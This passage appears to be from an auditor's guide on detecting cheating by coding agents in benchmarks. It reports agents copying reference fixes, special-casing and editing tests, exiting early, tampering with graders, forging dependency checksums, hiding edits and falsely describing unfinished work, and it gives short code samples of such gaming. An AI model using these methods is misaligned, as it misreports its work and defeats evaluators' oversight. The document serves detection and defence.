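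Besides package registries and web archives, Poolside's agents tried Bitbucket, another site that hosts repositories. Copies of a popular project exist in so many places that a list of forbidden sites will probably be incomplete.

The benchmark itself may be online too. Jain describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench on another website, with the hidden tests and the reference fix on the same page. Such a copy helps the agent even more than the project's pull request, because it shows exactly how the patch will be graded. NIST cites work by Scale AI on models that used search tools to look up answers to questions in other kinds of benchmarks. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

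Tasks that do not come from a public repository can still have public answers. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, the agent must extract the player's moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork I*. Nearly 20 minutes into a run, GPT-5.4 searched for the video's title with the word "commands", and then for the same route on a site where players publish their fastest games. Poolside counts this as a search for the reference solution. The agent needed network access to download the video, so the evaluator could not simply have disconnected it.

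### How an agent learns that a fix exists

An agent is more likely to search for a fix if it has reason to think one exists. Jain gives an example from SWE-bench Multilingual, a task based on a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, as a programmer normally would, but it ran the copy of jq installed on the system instead of building the program from the task's source code. The image was built after the developers fixed jq, so the installed copy already contained the fix and the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the issue, which pushed it towards looking for the solution.

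The installed program didn't show the agent how to fix anything, but a newer installed copy of a Python project could contain the fix itself, because installed packages usually include readable source files. Auditors can check for this by comparing the version of every installed copy with the version at the base commit. They should also check package caches, since Gui found agents searching both installed packages and caches for newer source code.

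Evidence that a task is old is harder to remove from the environment than the fix itself. An issue from 2019 refers to old version numbers, and a capable model may recognise the project and infer that its developers fixed the bug long ago. In the pytest run, Claude 4 Sonnet could see the later commits, but another model could have guessed from version 5.2.4 alone that the bug had been fixed.

### Connecting the search to the patch

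An agent can run a suspicious command without copying anything. In Poolside's Django example, the command to download the repository failed with exit code 128, which git uses for serious errors, so the agent got no commits to read from it. A search of the trajectories for `git clone` would flag this run along with those where the download succeeded.

Reviewers therefore need to check the command, its output and the next edit in the trajectory. The output shows whether the agent received the fix, a list of files or only an error message, and the edit shows whether the agent used what it received. Ludwig and colleagues similarly counted the runs that attempted a shortcut, those in which the shortcut succeeded, and those in which it succeeded and the run passed the tests. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open, the figures were 90.1%, 79.2% and 72.1%. They cover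 all types of shortcut, including code recalled from training. Reporting only the first figure would have overstated the share of runs that passed with such help by 18 percentage points.

Copying is sometimes obvious. In one of Jain's examples, Composer 2.5 displayed a later commit with `git show`, then used `git cherry-pick` to apply that commit's changes to the current files, without doing any programming in between. More often, the agent reads the fix and types out its own version. Distinctive details in that version, such as the name of a helper function, point to copying if the trajectory first shows them in material the agent looked up.

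Sometimes the agent finds the tests instead of the fix. Jain describes a run in which the agent obtained the hidden test files, read which error message they expected, and wrote that exact string into the code. A comparison might show little resemblance between this patch and the reference fix, because the agent copied from the tests.

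## Checking whether the code was written for the tests

An agent that knows what results the tests check for can pass them without the developers' fix. It can write code that only produces those results, or change the tests so that its code passes. The trajectory may then show only edits and test runs, so an auditor has to read the submitted code as well as the commands the agent ran.

### Special-casing, test editing and early exit

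Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the tests try it on three lists. An agent could submit this:

```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if items == [9, 7]:
        return [7, 9]
    if items == [4, 4, 0]:
        return [0, 4, 4]
    return items
```

The function passes all three tests and returns any other list unchanged. This is special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. It works only if the agent knows or guesses the inputs. Running the function on a fourth list would reveal the special-casing.

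An agent can also leave a faulty function alone and edit the test instead. If the function returns lists in their original order, one changed line is enough:

```
-    assert sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
+    assert sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
```

An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening or deleting the check in the test file. This raises its score only if the grader runs the agent's copy of the file. An auditor can find such edits by comparing the test files before and after the run. Programmers often add tests when they fix a bug, so the edits that matter are those that remove or weaken a check.

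A third method is to end the test program before it can report a failure:

```python
import sys

def sort_numbers(items):
    sys.exit(0)
```

When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit status, and 0 conventionally means success. If the tests are an ordinary script, the first call to `sort_numbers` ends it with status 0 before the script has compared anything. A grader that reads only the exit status then records a pass, while one that looks for each test's result by name finds none and records a failure.

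### When these methods can raise a score

SWE-bench blocks most of this. The grader runs its own copy of the hidden tests, so weakening the tests in the container gains the agent little. Exiting the test run early doesn't help either, since a missing test counts as a failure.

An agent can still special-case a hidden test if it can guess what the test contains. An issue often includes an example of the bug, and a patch written only for that example will pass if the hidden test repeats it. CAISI found five cases of o4-mini passing without a genuine fix, which suggests that this was uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, at least for that model.

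The risk is greater when the agent can see the tests, as in many benchmarks that ask it to build a program from scratch, or when hidden tests leak, as in Jain's example of the copied error message. It also matters in training, because a model rewarded for passing tests it could see or edit may learn to game tests and keep doing so even when it gains nothing.

### The first cases and later system cards

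Anthropic described this behavior in February 2025 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The model occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and it sometimes changed the tests to match its code's output. It usually tried several times to write a general solution, then wrote special cases when those attempts failed, particularly if the tests had conflicting requirements. It often labelled these special cases with a comment such as `# special case for test XYZ`.

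Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic reduced it before release and advised developers using the model to watch for many rounds of editing and testing on a single file, comments that suggest test-specific handling, and unexpected changes to test files. An auditor can search trajectories and patches for all three. The comments are the easiest to find, but searching for them misses any special cases that the model didn't label.

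In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* that a model in training made tests pass trivially. According to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the paper showed that models trained with reinforcement learning exploited test harnesses and that the behaviour transferred across domains. One remedy was to repair the training environment each time a new exploit appeared.

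*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides wider evidence that training contributes to gaming. It compares four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, and it roughly quadrupled on average across the three coding settings.

In its later system cards, Anthropic measures the problem for each model. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, quoted in Taucher (2025), distinguishes hard-coding (returning the expected values directly) from special-casing (writing a solution that is not general enough). The sorting function above does both. The card also covers a set of impossible tasks. Anthropic (2025) first published incorrect numbers for these tasks and corrected them in September.

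*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How, a technology website, give more recent results on impossible coding problems:

| Model | Gaming rate | Rate with an instruction against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

These are second-hand figures from a private test, and they may rest on few attempts. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, Mythos Preview's lead over the other two models without the instruction would be only three attempts. The table is still good evidence that special-casing and test editing did not end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

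### ImpossibleBench

Impossible tasks make gaming easier to measure because an honest agent should fail them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a set of these tasks that others can run. It is the study NIST cited for the finding that more capable models cheat more.

Zhong and colleagues started with two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems). They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways to contradict the task's description. A one-off change replaces one expected result with a wrong one, so that, for instance, `sort_numbers([3, 1, 2])` would have to return `[1, 3, 2]`. A conflicting change keeps the correct check and adds a wrong one, so that the same call would have to return two different answers.

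The researchers checked each altered SWE-bench task by running the reference fix and an empty patch against it, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. There were also 103 contest problems in each version, which they could not check this way because the problems had no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions put the description first, told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and forbade changes to the tests. An agent that passed had therefore broken at least one instruction, if the task was truly impossible. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the models passed at these rates:

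| Model | Passed one-off SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models did not always cheat more. GPT-5 performed best on the original tasks and cheated most on the one-off versions, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

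GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%). In those runs the model had no tools. It received the tests as text and submitted a function, so it couldn't edit the test file. The contest problems were also much smaller than the SWE-bench tasks. Either difference could explain the lower rate, and it's unclear from these two results how much each contributed.

The models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one Django task, the test required a single value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 put the value inside an object that compared equal to any string, so both checks passed. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that detected the test's inputs and returned a different database name on the second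 call.

Neither trick is visible in the test files, and neither looks like the stored answers in the sorting example. So an auditor reading a patch should be suspicious of any code that changes how values are compared, or that makes a function's result depend on how many times a program has called it, unless the task gives a reason for it.

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task, the more often models cheated to pass its impossible version, perhaps because working around a test also requires understanding the code. Gui, however, saw agents search for existing fixes mostly on the hardest tasks. An auditor who reads only the hard tasks could therefore find much of the copying but miss much of the special-casing.

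#### Hiding or write-protecting the tests

Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents writing unusually permissive code to allow for tests they couldn't see. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, because they could no longer check their work against the tests.

When the tests were read-only, the agents could run but not change them, and the researchers undid any edits before scoring. This restored the agents' performance on the original tasks. It greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but the OpenAI models could still use special-casing and the altered comparisons.

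Letting agents submit repeatedly and learn which tests had failed also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Evaluators who want to know how well an agent works with feedback have to accept some added risk of cheating.

#### How impossible the tasks are

Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as proof of cheating, which is slightly too strong. In one of their examples, the task is to fix an Astropy error message so that it names a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The altered test requires the message to match both `random_attr`, the attribute, and `prop`, the property. Pytest's `match` option accepts the text anywhere in a message, so a message that named the missing attribute and also mentioned the property could satisfy both checks.

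An honest fix might also pass the altered tests, and the quality control would not have caught this because it showed only that the reference fix failed them. Such cases are probably too few to explain rates of 50% or more, and the near-zero rate with hidden tests also suggests that agents seldom passed by accident. A reviewer should still read a passing patch before calling it gaming.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

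Impossible tasks show how often an agent games tests when honest work can't pass. Most tasks in a normal benchmark are solvable, and there an auditor can compare the agent's results on tests it saw with its results on tests it didn't. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench (May 2026) around this comparison. For each run they calculate

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

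The invented sorting function would pass 100% of its visible tests and hardly any others, so its gap would be close to 100 percentage points.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests check the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may check both in one query. The specification covers everything in the held-out tests, and a reference program passes both sets.

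In nearly all settings, agents passed almost all the visible tests. Their results on the held-out tests varied far more.

In the most blatant case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and saved their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The compiler Codex wrote computed an identifier for each program it received, looked up that identifier in the table and produced instructions to print the saved output. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

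Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run. That version had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE, the search program directing the run, had the agent produce many versions and kept those with the best scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table over the compiler.

#### What a gap can mean

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they classified few cases as deliberate exploits like the table. More often, the agent had written real code for each feature but hadn't made the features work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. They accept that this was not deliberate, and it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary unfinished program.

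Their test of a separate compiler supports the same point. Claude Opus 4.6 had written this 186,000-line compiler under human supervision and without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the tests used in its development had not covered. A gap of this size can therefore arise without anyone fitting the code to SpecBench's visible tests, simply because the held-out tests require more of the code.

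Zhao and colleagues also gave agents more visible tests, including some that combined features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but had lacked feedback. But the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also produced failures.

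Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. These results are compatible because a stronger model can more often write a program that really works, which closes the gap in SpecBench, and can also find more ways around a test that can't be passed honestly. An auditor who finds a large gap has reason to read the code, which will usually show whether the agent stored answers or left the job unfinished.

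Held-out tests can also miss gaming. On EvilGenie, another benchmark, judge models detected it better than held-out tests did, according to Zhao and colleagues.

### Passing every test without delivering the product

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied agents that passed accurate tests while leaving out the thing they had been asked to build. The researchers gave agents a working data table for web pages, written with the React framework, and asked them to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library that other programmers could reuse.

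A suite of 222 tests checked how the table behaved in a browser. A library can't run in a browser by itself, so the tests operated a small demonstration page that was supposed to use it. The agents never saw the tests' code, but in some runs they could execute the suite and see each test's name and whether it passed.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot agent with two models, three times each under three conditions. They then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four functions, such as sorting and selecting rows:

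| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs in which the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning not to treat the tests as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries and no demonstration pages, so the researchers added pages to score them. With access, all but one run scored nearly perfectly, but in seven of 12 runs the page did some or all of the library's work. In the exception, which scored 161, the agent never ran the tests and also delivered a library without a page, which the researchers scored afterwards.

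Some agents wrote library code that the page never called. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the code with instructions that did nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. An auditor can use this method on any large submission. If disabling the code that is supposed to do the work changes no test result, something else is making the tests pass.

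In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library. Its final message still described a finished version with sorting, selection and resizing. The run scored 221, while a run without the tests scored 189 but delivered more of what the task asked for.

This small study covers one task, with three runs for each combination of model and condition, so it can't establish how common the behaviour is. It does show that hiding the tests' code is not enough to keep an agent from writing for the tests, because the tests' names and results gave the agent enough information to do so.

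### When the test is wrong

When a test contradicts the written description, programmers sometimes follow the test, because the description may be out of date and on many projects the tests are the most reliable record of what the software should do. An agent that satisfies a wrong test might be making the same judgement, and if so, it would be unfair to call it a cheat. This objection is strongest for ImpossibleBench, which consists entirely of wrong tests.

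Zhong and colleagues gave agents instructions of varying strictness. In the strictest version, they told agents to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to shape the code to pass it. On contest problems with such contradictions, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest. The loose instructions required code that followed the specification and forbade editing the tests, but did not cover what to do about a bad test. In many of those cases, GPT-5 may therefore have been guessing what the user wanted.

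On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still passed 54% under the strict wording. That is harder to excuse, but the harness made the instruction harder to follow. It reported each failed submission and made the agent continue for a fixed number of turns, even if the agent had concluded that it should stop. When the researchers added a way to flag the task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The OpenAI models could evidently recognise many of the faulty tasks, but passed them when they had no way to flag them and end the run.

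The kind of contradiction also matters. If one expected value is wrong, an agent can sincerely believe the test is correct. In one Django task, the description said new option names should take priority, but an altered test required the old ones to. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old priority and justified it as backward compatibility. Its reasoning doesn't show whether it misunderstood the task or found an excuse. If two checks require different answers to the same question, no reading of the task justifies using a counter to pass both. Deleting one of the two checks would be sensible on a real project, but the instructions here forbade it.

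Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave agents contest problems that each contained one wrong test. The agent had three attempts at each problem and saw the expected and actual results after each one. By default, it could also enter a command to withdraw if it couldn't solve the problem or noticed a mistake. They counted gaming only when the agent submitted code that passed every test, including the wrong one. An agent with the withdrawal option might still have mistaken the wrong test for a correct one, but it didn't have to pass it.

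The objection hardly applies to the other two studies, because their tests were correct. In SpecBench, the reference program passes both the visible and the held-out tests, so an agent never has to choose between the tests and the specification. In *Building to the Test*, the original React table passes all 222 tests, and the task explicitly asked for reusable parts instead of a single demonstration. Ma and colleagues still decline to call the result cheating, because the agents passed accurate tests without seeing the test code. But the runs that bypassed the library would count as gaming, whatever the agent intended.

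## Checking whether the agent altered what the grader saw

A patch with no copied fix and no special-casing can still pass without solving the task. The agent may have altered the test program, a library the program loads, or the file that stores the test results, and the change may not appear in the patch.

Some graders run the tests in the container the agent has just used, so anything the agent installed, replaced or left running is still there. Others start a fresh container but trust the test program's report, even though the submitted code runs alongside that program and can influence the report. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares several common setups. The table combines its findings with what Dan and colleagues report about SWE-Bench Pro.

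| Benchmark | Where the tests run | What carries over from the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's container | Everything |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent's machine | Everything |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original harness | The agent's container | Everything except the test files, which the grader restores |
| SWE-bench | A fresh container | The patch |
| DeepSWE | A separate container | The patch |
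| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | A fresh container | The patch |

Leftover changes can also make an honest agent fail. In two of the three harnesses that Dan and colleagues compared, the agent and the grader used different versions of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Thirteen runs counted as failures because the agent rebuilt a library with its own version of Node and the grader then crashed on that library.

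### Exploits built to test the benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far someone could exploit such weaknesses on purpose. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's grading code, list its flaws and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

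BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It listed 219 flaws, but a few general ones accounted for most of the inflated scores. The main flaw in Terminal-Bench was that the agent and the grader shared a container, while in SWE-bench Verified it was that the grader accepted the test output without checking it.

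These scores also depend on the attacker's skill. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same group in which the exploit for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, scored 73%. A month later, BenchJack's exploit passed almost all of the benchmark's tasks.

A score of this kind measures the benchmark's weakness. It is not evidence about any model's past score, because Wang and colleagues set out to cheat and a model taking the test normally may never have tried. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 3 task about matching telecom records in which one agent worked out the matches from the data it had received and another downloaded the hidden answers. Both got full marks. An auditor can use BenchJack's findings to decide where to look, but needs evidence from the run itself to say that an agent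 used a weakness.

Wang and colleagues also had a second agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but BenchJack soon found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design, because repairing the code does not separate the agent from the grader.

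### Tampering that agents attempted unprompted

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published some of the best-known early cases in June 2025. In one, according to Houlamy and colleagues, a model's code searched the call stack (the record of functions a program is currently running) and took the answer the scorer had already calculated. In another, a model replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that accepted every submission. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that models manipulated the timer used to measure their code's speed.

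Most of the published rates concern RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine-learning engineering tasks, and they vary widely:

| Models and tasks | Share of runs with gaming | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Certain RE-Bench tasks with a visible scoring function | 100% | Buntz |
| o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks not specified | More than 30% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, RE-Bench and HCAST (a set of software tasks), in a separate METR study | 2.3% (18 of 789) | *EvilGenie* (2025) |

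In one of the most heavily gamed tasks, the agent must speed up a model's training script while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the model) almost the same as a reference copy. An agent can game this by skipping the training and submitting the reference weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, reports that METR found a gaming rate of almost 100% on this task. In the replication, a judge model labelled all ten of o3's runs as gaming, though the author had tried the judge on only a few examples.

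METR's rates overstate how often models altered the grader, because they include cases where a model copied the weights, which leaves the scoring code untouched. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling the rates, because they depend on the task, the harness and whether the model could inspect the scoring code. They describe models from 2025 and can't be used to estimate the rate for a current model on SWE-bench.

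#### Forged dependencies in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Newer cases come from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues had closed the network, so agents sometimes couldn't download a library they needed, and some made a fake one.

The cases involved projects in the Go programming language. Go's tools keep downloaded libraries in a shared folder, the module cache, and check them against a list of checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented checksum entries or edited the module cache in three tasks. Claude Opus 5 and the model Inkling forged a version of a library and invented a checksum entry to go with it. Dan and colleagues do not say in how many tasks those two did this.

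All of these runs passed in the agent's container, where the forged files were still in place, but failed in a clean container that received only the patch. The original harness would have recorded them all as passes.

The effect on the scores would have been small, because Gemini's three tasks make up less than half a percent of the 642-task benchmark. The agents may not have meant to deceive the grader, since a programmer without a network connection might also build a stand-in for a missing library to test code. The failing grade is still correct, because the submitted patch doesn't work without files the agent left out.

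#### Attempts that did not raise a score

A regrade reveals only tampering that changed a result. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) also looked for unsuccessful attempts. They ran each of 14 models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks. Language models then read all 2,912 trajectories, and people checked each case that the researchers counted.

Attempts at gaming of any kind were found in 38 runs (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% (11 of its 208 runs). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran separately and used its own copies of the source and the checking code. Inkling, for example, tried to hide edits to files outside the permitted folders by editing the program that collected its changes.

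Eight attempts earned some reward. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Their count may be too low because people checked only the cases that the models flagged.

### Regrading in a clean container

The remedy for tampering outside the patch is to grade the patch in a new container. In Dan and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator saves the agent's changes as a patch when the run ends, creates a new container from the original task image, applies the patch there and runs the same tests. Replaced programs and edited library folders stay in the old container, and only the new grade counts.

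Test results can vary between runs even without tampering. When a patch's grade in the agent's container differs from its grade in a clean one, Dan and colleagues therefore grade it twice more in clean containers and use the majority of the three clean results. The tasks for an auditor to read first are those that passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one.

Dan and colleagues did not use this procedure when they compared harnesses. They tested three models, including Inkling, and graded each run once, in the agent's container, so a forged library could have counted as a pass.

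The patch is only as reliable as the program that collects it, as Inkling's attempt in OWE-Bench shows. A repository's git settings can hide a changed file, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, records the agent's changes without relying on those settings.

Some tasks, including some in Terminal-Bench, ask for a set of files or a configured system rather than a patch. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a way to decide what to move to the clean container in these cases. The researchers run the reference solution in a disposable container, note which files it changes, and use them to list the outputs the grader should receive. If the list is too broad, tampered files can reach the grader along with the agent's work.

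A compiled file may not match the source code the agent submitted, so the grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ignores any compiled files in the agent's workspace and rebuilds the program from source. It also runs the agent's code under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score.

Some evaluators still grade in the agent's container and add safeguards. In *sudo L7*, the evaluators stop any processes the agent left running and compare the grading program with its official release. They also record signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a result file that existed before grading began. An auditor who has only the agent's old container can look for the same signs.

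### Tampering inside the patch

A clean container doesn't protect against what is in the patch, because the evaluator copies the patch into the container. In BenchJack's exploit for SWE-bench Verified, the patch added a nine-line file that the test program loaded automatically, and the file changed the reported test results to passes. SWE-bench already used a fresh container, but the grader applied the whole patch and then relied on the test program's report.

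Zheng and colleagues describe a less obvious case in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent's patch switched off part of the proof checker and then supplied an invalid proof. The grader applied the patch in a separate environment, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave it full marks. The agent had also tried to edit some saved build files, but it abandoned the attempt and the edit never reached the grader. An auditor who noticed only that attempt would have misidentified why the patch passed.

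Zheng and colleagues' collection includes runs in which someone had induced the agent to cheat, so this case doesn't show that agents switch off proof checkers unprompted. They found gaming in 69% of 456 labelled runs, but for the same reason, that figure doesn't estimate how often gaming normally happens.

CAISI found unprompted cases in its SWE-bench Verified logs. According to NIST, agents in at least 0.2% of the logs passed tests by commenting out assertions, which are checks that stop a program when a condition is false. Houlamy and colleagues describe one such assertion as part of the code that the agent had to fix. An edit like that is part of the agent's patch, so regrading the patch would repeat the false pass.

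An auditor therefore has to inspect the patch as well. Dan and colleagues look for lines that redirect a library to files inside the patch, checksums for libraries that the task image doesn't contain, and large new folders that imitate an outside library. In a Python project, the auditor should also question any new file that changes how the tests run or report their results, unless the task calls for one.

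Houlamy and colleagues propose SplitBench, a framework that runs the agent's code in one environment and judges the results in another, so that the code cannot report its own success. To test the earlier sorting function, a trusted program would send the list `[3, 1, 2]` to the function's environment, receive a list back and compare it with `[1, 2, 3]`. The expected answer never enters the environment that the agent's code could control, so taking over the test program there would not reveal it.

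SplitBench converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design, and the new grades agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of attempts. During the conversion, coding agents devised 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it looks because each converted task was required to reject the attacks devised for it.

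In a separate, harder trial, Houlamy and colleagues told agents to attack the converted tasks and let them read the grading code, but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were too weak to detect wrong solutions.

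## Telling cheating from legitimate lookup, memory and faulty tests

An auditor needs to define cheating before counting cases of it, because the definition can greatly change the count. When Ludwig and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network blocked, their judge models flagged 34.0% of runs as helped by a shortcut. In almost all of these, the agent had written code that the model had memorized in training. Gui treats such recall as honest work, so by that definition the figure would be close to zero.

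Published definitions of cheating use one or more of four criteria: the agent broke an explicit instruction, used information from after the task's starting point, went looking for the answer itself, or passed without the skill that the benchmark measures.

### Four criteria for cheating

The easiest of these to check is whether the agent broke an instruction. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-Bench Pro prompts that forbade using online solutions specific to the task or copying from other branches, tags or logs. Because the prompt explicitly forbids this, Poolside considers it fair to penalise an agent that copies a fix anyway.

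An instruction covers only what its author thought to forbid, and it can also forbid too much. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an overly broad rule in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. The prompt told agents not to look up further information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions outside the task's scope as cheating, as well as those the rules prohibit.

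If cheating means using information from after a task's starting point, commit dates settle many cases. Ludwig and colleagues let agents read the base commit and its ancestors but not later commits. Dates don't help detect special-casing, because an agent can write code for a known test without any later information. Some tasks also have no starting date because they don't come from a project's history.

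Gui's definition of cheating depends on both dates and the agent's purpose. An agent cheats if it searches later commits for the fix, but not if it happens to see them while running a common command. Failed searches also count as cheating, although they can't raise a score. The agent's purpose can be hard to establish, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An auditor who requires a stated intention will therefore miss cases.

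The remaining criterion depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. According to NIST, an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between the intended task and its implementation in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI's *Background* explains that this depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's, so an agent can cheat without breaking any rule in the prompt. If such exploits counted as legitimate, models that keep to the spirit of a task would be at a disadvantage against models that exploit its loopholes.

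This fits the purpose of an audit best, since the auditor wants to know whether the score reflects the skill, but someone has to define that skill. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI found no preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published trajectories. Jain adds that some evaluations test how well agents use the material around a codebase, so broad access may be part of the task.

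### Applying the criteria to borderline cases

The four criteria give different answers in the cases that auditors find hardest:

| Case | Broke an instruction? | Used later information? | Sought the answer? | Passed without the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing all history with a routine command | Only if the prompt forbids it | Yes, if the agent uses later commits | No, if it was only browsing | Only if the patch draws on the fix |
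| Inspecting installed packages to repair a build | Usually not | Possibly, if the packages are newer than the code | No | No |
| Reading a similar published program | Depends on the wording | Can't say without a starting date | Unclear | Depends on how much the agent reused |
| Searching the web when no rule forbids it | No | Depends on the page | Depends on the query | Yes, if the agent found and used the fix |

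#### Viewing all history

Gui counts `git log --all` as honest because programmers use it routinely and it doesn't directly target any later commits it shows. Ludwig and colleagues gave their judge models the same command as an example of cheating. Kahn reported the later commits to the SWE-bench team as a loophole in the environment. This is compatible with Gui's view, because an environment can leak the answer even to an agent that was only browsing.

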